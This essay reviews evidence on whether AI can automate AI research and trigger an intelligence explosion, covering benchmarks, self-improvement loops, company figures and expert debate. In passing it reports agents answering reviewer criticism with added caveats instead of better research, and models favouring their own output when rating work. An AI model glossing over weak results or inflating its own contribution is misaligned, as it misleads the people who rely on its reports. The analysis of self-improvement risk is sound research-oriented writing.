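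Fourati supports the 24% figure by noting that GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. One model's results on one test are weak support, especially since scores on that test rose so quickly soon afterward.

The generalised mean has the same form as the production function that economists use for tasks that resist automation. Its exponent p corresponds to (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. The arithmetic mean treats abilities as perfect substitutes, the geometric mean sets σ at 1, and the minimum sets it at 0. The choice of p is a matter of definition for general intelligence, but for a particular kind of work it depends on whether one ability can in fact make up for another. The ten scores don't contain that information, whichever mean is used. For example, an AI with no long-term memory might manage a short research project by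 rereading its notes but fail at one lasting months.

Testers also decide which skills to include. *A Definition of AGI* leaves out physical skills, whereas *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives half of its generality score to sensing and movement. A system that was perfect at every kind of reasoning but had no body would score 50% on the second measure, even though sensing and movement are irrelevant to a feedback loop that runs entirely on computers.

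Under another scoring rule, work passes only if it meets every requirement, and this can hide steady progress. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a system meets each independently with the same probability. At 65% per requirement, it would meet all ten about 1% of the time. That rises to 14% of the time at 82% per requirement, about 60% at 95%, and about 90% at 99%. Real requirements vary in difficulty, and the last ones may be much harder than the rest. Still, a system can go from failing nearly every task to passing most without any sudden change in ability.

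### Whether abilities rise together

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The average correlation between tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, and a single general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in scores. If AI systems had a similar factor, failure in one domain would be a reason to expect weakness in others, which would strengthen the failed-task argument.

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) looked for a general factor in test results published on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many of the models there are near-copies of one another, so Ilić and Gignac reduced the collection from 3,862 to 591 distinct models. They compared these on 12 tests of reasoning, specialised knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. Models that scored higher on one test tended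 to score higher on the others, and Ilić and Gignac found a strong general factor. Models with more parameters scored higher on this factor, with diminishing returns.

Developers who spend more on training get models that are better at most things, which explains the result. *A Definition of AGI* cites this study as finding that capabilities follow the computing power used in training. A general factor in AI therefore need not reflect any single mental ability. The factor also describes differences between models, so it cannot reveal a weakness they all share. If every model scored zero for storing memories, that score could not correlate with anything, and the general factor would look just as strong. All 12 tests used text, so the study also could not show whether models that reason well in words can see or hear well.

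Other results suggest that the connection weakens among the best models and outside standard tests. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* divides Epoch AI's index by subject. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but its 164 in software engineering was behind Fable 5.1's 167. It is more striking that two models that roughly tie on the index scored 17 points apart in Epoch AI's November test. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard's *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) also found that models with higher ARC-AGI scores were not necessarily the ones people preferred in LMArena, where users compare answers from two models. However, people may prefer an answer for its tone, so this is weaker evidence about ability than Epoch AI's grading.

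Knowing a model's strengths helps somewhat in predicting its other abilities, mostly because newer and larger models are better overall, but it is little help in predicting whether the model has a particular weakness.

### Ability and preparation

A high score can reflect a general ability or training for that kind of test. Ilić and Gignac do not settle which of these their factor represents. They say language models may show "artificial achievement", comparable to what a student has learned, rather than intelligence.

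ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 are both supposed to measure how well a system handles something new, but GPT-5.5 scored 85% on the first and 0.43% on the second. Learning to solve the grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 evidently did not give it the ability to explore the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. Later models mastered the games, but the scores alone don't show whether they had become better at learning in general or their developers had trained them on many similar games.

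*A Definition of AGI* recommends rewording questions, or asking similar new ones, to catch systems that were trained on the test. ARC Prize keeps some of its environments secret. These precautions work against memorised answers but not against a developer who trains a system on the test's general format. Dhar and colleagues explain the difference with a story about three engineers, one of whom builds a robot for handball and badminton because those games are on the test. The robot then fails at polo. They propose measuring generality as average performance over the whole range of tasks a system might meet. They also propose checking how success falls as tasks get harder, since two systems with the same average can fail at very different things.

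Someone still has to choose which tasks to include and how much each one counts. For recursive self-improvement, the natural choice is the tasks that AI research requires. Memorised exam answers are useless for those tasks, but extensive practice at designing and running experiments might help.

### How quickly failures go out of date

| Test | Earlier best score | Best score in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
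| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (May 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Under 1% (March 2026) | 79% on the standard setup, 100% on an adapted one |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (early 2025) | 74.2%, with tools |
| Epoch AI's staff tasks | 65% of requirements (October 2026) | 82% of requirements, with no task up to standard |

AI failed ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 but no longer did within eight months, so that failure stopped being evidence that AI could not drive an intelligence explosion. Other failures ended as quickly. Mantell and Stewart report that the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty in six months.

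The failures on real work have lasted longer. One likely reason is that developers have a less clear signal to train on. A computer can check immediately whether a player has won a game, but only an experienced person can tell whether a chart is cluttered or a finding is important. Hong, Burnham and Bye observed that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. This fits Reed's argument that AI improves at what it can practise.

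The real-work results can change quickly, though. The best average in Epoch AI's test rose 17 points between the October and November results. But GPT-6.2 Astra averaged no higher than GPT-6 Astra in that test, despite doing better on the standard benchmarks. Two rounds are too few to establish a trend. The Remote Labor Index figure of 2.5% is for agents from October 2025, and given the changes in the other tests' results, it is very weak evidence about agents a year later.

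### Self-improvement inside a broad test

*A Definition of AGI* lists general intelligence separately from the ability to drive the feedback loop, which it calls "Recursive AI". It defines Recursive AI as a system that can carry out all of AI research and development without people and produce markedly more advanced systems. It also notes that some of the types of AI on its list could arrive before AGI. By this account, a score below 100% does not rule out recursive self-improvement.

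A test's total score can hide how well a system does at self-improvement, even when the test includes it. GDPx, which the consultancy SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, covers 11 valuable fields, including law, biology, chip design and recursive self-improvement. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scored 12% at launch. If each field had equal weight, a system that was perfect at recursive self-improvement and useless at everything else would score only 9%, while a system with the opposite abilities would score 91%. The total would rank the second system far above the first, although the first would be the greater concern for anyone worried about an intelligence explosion.

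Later that month, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on the test's 206 tasks but described it as bad at software engineering, which AI researchers do every day. The scores for separate fields are therefore more useful here than the overall ranking.

Testing is also much more thorough in some kinds of work than in others. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* collects 29 benchmarks and finds that they cover 208 of 923 occupations and about 5% of the tasks those occupations involve. They cover 29 of the 36 occupations in computing and mathematics but only 12 of the 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. Existing tests are too narrow to show that a system can do everything people do, as Good's ultraintelligent machine would have to. They are better suited to finding weaknesses in the computer-based work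 that a software explosion would require, provided testers report results for that work separately and repeat the tests with each new generation of models.

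## Tests of AI at doing AI research

Researchers can also test AI directly on AI research, the skill that a software explosion needs.

### The tasks that make up AI research

Research engineers and research scientists drive the research at most leading AI companies. According to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), research engineers write the code for experiments, keep them running, fix bugs and collect data. Research scientists propose hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing power. Toner and colleagues arrange this work on a ladder, from engineering through conducting experiments and proposing ideas to setting the direction of a whole research programme. In January 2026, they knew of no benchmark for proposing ideas or setting direction.

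Researchers often call good judgement about such decisions "research taste". *TastyBench* separates strategic taste, which includes choosing a problem worth solving, from tactical taste, which means designing good experiments and interpreting the results. Tests of tactical taste appeared in 2026, but there is still very little evidence about strategic taste.

| Task | Tests by December 2026 |
|---|---|
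| Writing code, running it and debugging | Many benchmarks |
| Choosing experiments and interpreting results | A direct comparison with experts on small problems |
| Proposing ideas | Only as part of larger tests |
| Judging which proposals to pursue | A benchmark limited to AI safety research |
| Carrying out a whole project | Case studies of two projects |
| Setting the direction of a research programme | Hardly any |

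### Early benchmarks

Most of the early tests covered engineering. *MLE-bench* consists of 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to train the most accurate model. In the original tests, the best agent, which used OpenAI's o1-preview, did well enough for at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the competitions. By January 2026 the highest medal rate on a third-party tracker, Wizwand's *Machine learning engineering on MLE-bench (All)*, was 50.67%.

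In PaperBench, an agent has to replicate the results of published AI papers. Snorkel AI's *PaperBench* puts the best average score in 2025 at 21.0% across 20 papers. People with PhDs in machine learning, who had 48 hours per paper, did better on the papers they tried. RE-Bench consists of seven research engineering problems that agents and human experts attempt under time limits, according to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026).

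The first scores on these benchmarks come from models that are now far out of date. The tests are also all limited because someone other than the AI has already chosen the problem and decided what counts as success, and newer models have not changed this.

### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests whether AI can choose experiments as well as experts do. Its eight open-ended tasks include selecting training data, training language models, and making a model resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks private so that developers cannot train models on them.

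The model under test acts as the Researcher, and a separate AI agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, acts as the Coder. The Researcher describes an experiment in words. The Coder writes the code, runs it and reports the results, and the Researcher then decides what to try next. An attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits and with the same Coder. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. The main measure compares how much computing the expert and the model each need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing and the model needs 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2.

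Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the best models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months).

The quality of the final results shows no such acceleration. Measured against the experts' final scores, it doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. Both trends can hold at once. Suppose, as an invented example, that each doubling of computing time adds 0.1 to the score and that the expert reaches 1.0 after 40 hours. A model that is always 0.1 ahead of the expert reaches 1.0 after 20 hours and finishes at 1.1, while one that is always 0.2 ahead reaches 1.0 after 10 hours and finishes at 1.2. The multiplier doubles from 2 to 4, but the final score rises by only 9%.

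The multiplier is arguably the more important number for the feedback loop, because computing power for experiments is the most credible bottleneck. But the multiplier mostly measures how quickly a model reaches results that an expert could also reach within 40 hours, not whether the model could make discoveries that experts would miss. The three-month trend also covers less than a year.

Every model works with the same Coder, so the differences between their scores come from which experiments they choose and what they conclude from the results. The design leaves out programming skill and anything a researcher might learn from working directly with the code. Leaving out both seems to matter little for the score, since Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 as Researcher and 0.80 when it did both jobs itself. The experts also had an AI to do their coding, so the 2.3 compares AI working alone with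 experts who had AI help.

Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model sort 540 of the models' final submissions by originality, and it found none with a component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions had no such component either, so tasks of this size may not require much invention. Experts and models differed more clearly in how they checked their results. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run to check.

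Researchers also tested whether extra thinking can make up for limited computing power. When they made Opus 5.0 think much longer between experiments, it became 1.38 times as efficient, and total cost rose 53%. The 95% interval is 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no improvement.

Jaffe and Sherburn modeled what would happen if the TasteVal trend continued and applied to research at the largest scale. They used the model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which had found the loop too weak to sustain an acceleration. With AI directing every experiment and no spending on human researchers, the loop became self-sustaining over most of the plausible range of returns to better researchers, which are uncertain. If a third of the research budget still went to people, this happened only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of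 the budget. They call these results naive extrapolations rather than forecasts.

### Building the parts of an AI system

Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Singularity-Bench*, tested agents on building the software that AI development needs. The six tasks are:

- training a language model from scratch
- preparing a model to benefit from reinforcement learning
- training a coding agent by reinforcement learning
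- writing the software that runs a model with 320 billion parameters
- building a coding agent's scaffolding
- managing a cluster of chips that serves 28 models

Agents start from minimal code, have no internet access and get four to 12 hours. Zhou and colleagues compare each result with established human-built software on the same hardware.

Opus 5.5 matched or beat the human-built version on all six tasks. It scored 1.25 on the benchmark's overall index, about twice the other ten agents' average of 0.60. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it "may have the skills needed to reach the singularity".

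That goes too far, because most of the human-built systems are general tools or published recipes that their developers had not tuned for these tasks. The software for running models, for example, has to support many models and many kinds of use, while the agent only had to serve one model to one kind of customer. Every task also gave the agent a number to improve, so it never had to decide what was worth improving. Still, the result is strong evidence that engineering is no longer the main obstacle to automating AI research, at least at this scale.

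### Complete projects

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on whole projects. They gave agents running Opus 4.8 the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model credit, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would for a leading conference.

The authors rejected both papers, giving one a score of 2 out of 6 and the other a 1. The agents did all the engineering, including large literature reviews and hundreds of experiments, and started with ideas similar to the authors' own. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, inconclusive experiments. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five hours. The agents' own AI reviewers repeatedly judged the drafts too weak to accept, and the agents responded by adding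 caveats instead of changing the research. Both agents finished with more than half of their credit unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures.

The result rests on only two projects, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. But it is striking because the same model did nearly as well as the experts in TasteVal. The experiments in both tests were small enough for an agent to run many of them. The clearest difference is that TasteVal gave the model a reliable score after each submission, while in the open-ended projects it had to judge for itself whether it was making progress.

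Jaffe and Sherburn examined this difference by hiding the scoring method in four of their tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop is not statistically significant, and the experts never attempted the harder version, so they might have done worse too. The older Opus 4.5's multiplier fell by a similar proportion, so there is no sign that newer models are closing the gap.

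AI also has difficulty judging ideas before anyone has tried them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and measured how often their preferences matched those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. The test measures agreement with experts, who might be wrong about which proposal would have worked.

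Models newer than the ones Kirgis and colleagues used may already have overcome some of these failures. In Epoch AI's November test, however, the newest models still reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

How much this matters depends on how much of AI progress comes from open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much comes from improving results on well-defined measures. If most of it does, AI could automate most AI research while remaining poor at writing original papers. If progress depends on occasional new ideas that no existing measure would reward, people would still have to supply them, and the loop could run only as fast as they did so.

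In TasteVal, a model can recover from a bad choice because another experiment costs little. A company planning a training run that takes months on thousands of chips cannot try many versions, so its researchers have to predict what will work. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. The best models closed about half the gap between simply guessing that the score would match the previous one and making the best prediction that random variation allows. On the current trend, models would close 90% of the gap by October 2030. However, these experiments were small, and nobody has shown that skill at predicting them carries over to the largest training runs.

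### AI systems that improve AI systems

The tests described so far measure whether AI can do one round of research, but other experiments run several rounds and keep the improvements. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an agent spent eight days rewriting the scaffolding of a simple research agent. It proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven, which raised the research agent's score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that staff at the company behind the paper had developed over two years scored 0.749. The rewritten agent also matched or beat the staff's agent on four benchmarks that were not used to choose the rewrites, including one in weather forecasting.

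The seven accepted rewrites are less impressive than they sound. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate what would happen if no rewrite made any difference and the scores varied only by chance. The nth score has a 1/n chance of being the highest so far, so the expected number of accepted rewrites among 99 is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2.

Two more runs by Srikanth and colleagues ended with two and four accepted rewrites, about as many as chance alone would produce. The results on the four separate benchmarks are therefore much better evidence that the improvement was real.

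The improvement was also only in the research agent. The staff's agent, which proposed all the changes, stayed the same. Srikanth and colleagues then tested whether an improved agent would be better at proposing changes. They had one of the improved agents and the staff's agent each try to improve the same starting system, in three runs of 50 steps each. The final grades averaged 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the staff's, a comparison the researchers consider inconclusive.

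In *RSI-Env* (2026), the updated system makes the next improvement itself. One system answered 82% of a set of factual questions correctly, then changed its own scaffolding and reached 85%. The updated system then wrote 48 training examples, trained its model on them and reached 88%. These two gains of three points each are encouraging but too few to establish a trend. In other experiments in the paper, systems that improved on the target task sometimes got worse at others, and using a stronger model to make the improvements did not consistently give better results.

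Gains tend to shrink over repeated rounds of self-improvement. In *The Trinity* (2026), the average score on tasks the system had not trained on rose from 42.1 to 64.1 over four rounds, but 15.6 points of that gain came in the first round and only 6.4 in the other three combined. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) review earlier work in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* and conclude that most self-improvement loops level off quickly. Many of those loops changed only a model's prompts or its answers, and Ord expects gains to run out soon when the underlying model stays the same. A loop that trained better models might keep improving for longer.

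### A test for a loop that sustains itself

Walsh distinguishes doing a task from getting better at it, so a better system is not necessarily better at making improvements. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) makes this point even about research agents, because several gains in a row do not show that the method producing them has improved.

The size of the gains cannot establish whether the system is getting better at research either. Gains may shrink as a system that is improving at research approaches the highest possible score, or grow because improvements have become easy to find, with no change in the system's research ability.

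Chen and colleagues recommend a swap test, in which an earlier and a later system each try to improve the same starting system with the same budget. In one study they describe, MetaRSI, the original improver added 4.9 points to a system and the updated one added 7.2. The argument for an explosion needs this kind of evidence, but it is rare. Of 26 studies that claimed to have produced a better improver, only four compared earlier and later versions in this way.

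Even a successful swap test covers only one step. In the invented numbers below, each system tries to improve the same starting system, and the two loops don't differ until the second successor.

| System making the improvement | Points added in a loop that keeps going | Points added in a loop that levels off |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| First successor | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Second successor | 6.3 | 5.3 |
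| Third successor | 7.8 | 5.4 |

A convincing test would therefore need several generations:

1. The testers fix the computing power, time and human help available to each generation, including computing power for experiments.
2. The original system builds a successor, which builds the next system, and so on for at least five generations.
3. The testers score each generation on tasks that played no part in choosing the improvements.
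4. They run a swap test on every generation.
5. They repeat the whole sequence several times, along with a control in which the feedback is random.

The swap tests would show whether the systems were getting better at research, but not whether the loop was accelerating, because the remaining improvements might be getting harder to find faster than the systems were improving. To test for acceleration, the testers would have to check whether each gain of the same size in the actual sequence of systems took less time than the one before. If this held for five generations with nothing added from outside, it would be good evidence of a self-sustaining loop, though the loop could still stop at the sixth.

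Cost is the main obstacle. Srikanth and colleagues changed only scaffolding and still could not afford enough runs to settle a single comparison. A test in which each generation trains its successor from scratch would be far more expensive. Researchers can train a small language model in 12 hours, as in Singularity-Bench, but a model that small cannot do AI research, and models capable of it take months to train. At present only a few companies could run the full test. Their ordinary work is a poor substitute because they keep adding chips and staff while their models improve.

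## Reports from AI companies and the views of researchers

AI companies can see how much of their own research AI does. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures showing that AI's role in this research was growing very quickly. But most of the figures measure effort, not whether progress is getting faster, which an intelligence explosion requires.

### Anthropic's 26%

According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems completed 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. The figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes three measures for the public to follow: how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power.

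IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works entirely without people. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how much of the work AI did. Claude led about 26% of the work and at least collaborated on more than 90%, but none of the work reached AL5.

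IT之家 dates the starting figure of under 1% to February, a month earlier than Chan and colleagues do, but the rise is steep either way. A bigger worry is that one Claude model rated another's contribution. Models in Epoch AI's tests preferred their own output to better work by people, so a Claude rater might give Claude too much credit. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor these measures from inside the company, which should help.

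A task's level also depends on who did it, not on how important it was. Tidying a data file and choosing the design of the next model could both count as AL4. Still, the figure weakens the failed-task argument, because Claude models were already leading much of the research at a top AI company that autumn while falling short of Epoch AI's employee standard. A system that falls short on a broad test can evidently still contribute to the feedback loop, although it may not be able to run the loop alone.

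Anthropic had published other figures in June, in *When AI builds itself*. One is about judgement, which tests have found to be harder for AI than engineering. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which Claude had to choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its choices matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. That is a real improvement, but choosing the next step in somebody else's project is much easier than deciding which project to do.

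### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met its goal of having an automated research intern by September. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision.

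Chan and colleagues say OpenAI's systems "routinely" complete tasks that would take staff days. But in OpenAI's own data, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, although success rates rose between January and July.

OpenAI also reports that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, so a researcher who runs four agents for a full workday adds four agent-workdays, whether or not the agents find anything useful. Before June, total agent time was lower than total human time.

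The spending figures are more persuasive because they show what OpenAI is willing to give up for this help. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used over $600 of AI a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used over $7,000. OpenAI doesn't pay those prices itself, but it could have used the computing power to serve customers or run experiments.

OpenAI classified what the agents were doing and found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the text they produced. Measuring by text probably understates planning, since a decision about which experiment to run may take one sentence and the code for it thousands of lines. But OpenAI says separately that people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

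According to the same account, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August for security reasons, and the computing power those models used in one kind of training fell by 59.2% in the following week. Use by other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the drop. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, as one would expect if chips, rather than ideas or labour, were the scarce input.

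### Why a share of the work is not a speed-up

The published share of tasks done by AI can be the same whether or not AI has made research faster. Suppose a laboratory's staff complete 100 tasks a month, and AI agents then add 35 small checks and extra charts that nobody would have bothered with before. AI now does 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%, but research may be no faster. Now suppose instead that AI does 26 of the original 100 tasks instantly, and the staff spread themselves over the rest. AI's share is again 26%, but the old workload now takes 74% of the time, a speed-up of about 35%.

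A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls the fraction of work done by AI a "relatively useless" measure because having AI changes what work a company does. The fraction can also understate how much AI speeds up progress if the few tasks AI does include the one that was holding everybody up.

Researchers have measured the gap best in programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against the suspicion that AI merely produces bad code faster. But developers told to double a count can also do so by splitting their changes into smaller ones.

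Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to results MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. With a 180% increase, each release involved about twice as much coding activity as before. Some of the extra code may have made the releases better, but one would then expect more people to want them.

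Developers are also poor judges of their own speed. METR's 2025 trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks that 16 experienced developers needed to do on their own projects. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

METR's February 2026 follow-up, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, suggested that AI now speeds developers up. Developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and newly recruited developers took about 4% less. METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit, because some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back the tasks where they most wanted to use it.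 The 19% slowdown in the first trial is therefore out of date, but the developers' mistake about their own speed is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

Staff at Anthropic reported that Mythos, one of its models, made them four times as productive. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research doubts this figure and disputes Anthropic's statement that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold. Redwood Research guesses that a fivefold gain would be enough, and it reads another group's model as implying about eightfold. Even a perfect measurement of how much faster staff work would not settle how large a gain is needed to double the pace of progress, for which these estimates range from fivefold to 40-fold.

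### An outside estimate of the pace of progress

From August to October 2026, METR examined the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, with access to the company's internal data, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviews with staff. According to Globaia's account of the results, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

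METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. If that means 80% of the extra progress, AI's contribution alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It also found that AI was mostly assisting researchers and could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

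| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Approved code at Anthropic written by AI | Low single digits (January 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Research work at Anthropic led by AI | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| Agent-workdays per human workday at OpenAI | Below 1 (before June 2026) | 3.1 (August 2026) |
| Pace of Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks | 1 (March 2024 to October 2025) | About 2 (autumn 2026) |

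The last row is the only one that measures progress, and it changed the least and is the hardest to check. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its evaluators and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. The estimate is still better than anything a company has published about itself, because METR could say openly that its findings depended on redacted material.

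A further rise in the pace, from double to three or four times the original, would be evidence of a feedback loop if it happened as the models improved and without a matching increase in chips and staff. A pace that doubled and then levelled off would not be an explosion.

### Chan and colleagues against Naam

Two opposing accounts of this evidence came out on 27 and 28 September 2026. The second, the paper by Chan and colleagues, has more than 20 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They argue that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion because AI workers are easy to copy. Only thousands of people do frontier AI research today, and automation could add the equivalent of millions more, who would then help to build better successors.

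Chan and colleagues cite the companies' figures and the trend in benchmarks as evidence that automation is coming. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that, under some of their tentative extrapolations, AI would carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. Olson (2026) notes in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that Chan and colleagues accept that limited computing power, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns or long training runs could prevent an intelligence explosion.

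The day before, the futurist Ramez Naam had argued the opposite on the economics blog Noahpinion. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects progress to be incredibly rapid compared with nearly any other technology. But he calculates that the feedback loop "would need to be roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself". He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, and that impressive AI numbers translate into much smaller gains in actual progress. He adds that the pace has held up only because companies spend exponentially more resources, so better AI may be necessary just to keep it from falling.

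If ideas are getting harder to find, AI's share of the work could go from 1% to 26% while progress stayed as fast as before, which is a serious difficulty for anyone who cites the companies' figures. *Lossy self-improvement*, a post on the blog Interconnects, makes a related complaint. It predicts more and more repetition and waste as a company puts more agents on the same problem.

Naam's claim that there is no sign of a runaway acceleration needs some qualification. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. That speed-up roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. It probably came from this new training method and not from AI improving AI, since it began well before agents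 did much of the research. METR's estimate is stronger evidence against Naam's claim. It appeared five weeks after his essay, covers a later period, and attributes most of the speed-up to AI.

Chan and colleagues' best reply to Naam is that he measures a loop that still has people in it. Researchers have to read what the agents produce and decide what to do next, so most of the benefit of extra AI labour might appear only when nobody has to wait for them. This is a fair reply, but there are no data on a loop without people. Naam can answer that removing people does not create more chips, and that Chan and colleagues themselves list the supply of chips as a possible obstacle.

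The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Naam's multiple describes the loop as it stood in 2026. If the loop's strength doubled every year, a rate invented for illustration, it would become five to ten times stronger in about two to three and a half years, which is not far from the dates Chan and colleagues worry about. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also found the loop too weak, but by its rough figures the shortfall was less than twofold. Companies mostly keep private the measurements that would settle the size of the gap, and Naam asks for better data.

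Neither position depends on general intelligence. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has long argued that models are less productive than they seem because they lack basic abilities to learn, which is close to the missing-capacity version of the failed-task argument. Yet in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030. Noah Smith, who runs Noahpinion, was agnostic about Naam's conclusion. In November, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) doubted that people worried about AI safety should be arguing about an explosion at all. He thinks AI will soon be far beyond people at most things even if it improves at a steady pace.

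### What researchers expect

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit and five mentioned data.

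Fifteen of the researchers distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, rather than producing ideas. This fits the later finding that agents continue with weak projects when they have no score to judge their progress by.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvement, while several academics saw major obstacles. The company researchers attributed the difference to what they had seen, including confident objections that turned out to be wrong within two years. The sceptics pointed out that companies answer to investors and so have a reason to exaggerate. Academics face pressure too. One participant said that an academic who raises the subject risks being "derided for being a bit of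 a crackpot".

People who expect an explosion are also more likely to join a company that is trying to bring one about, as some participants acknowledged, so the gap between the two groups may have existed before any of them saw inside information. Selection also affects the sample as a whole. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and 25 accepted, ten of whom came through personal connections or other participants' recommendations. The interviews are good evidence about the reasons researchers give, but "20 of 25" is not a reliable estimate of the share of the profession.

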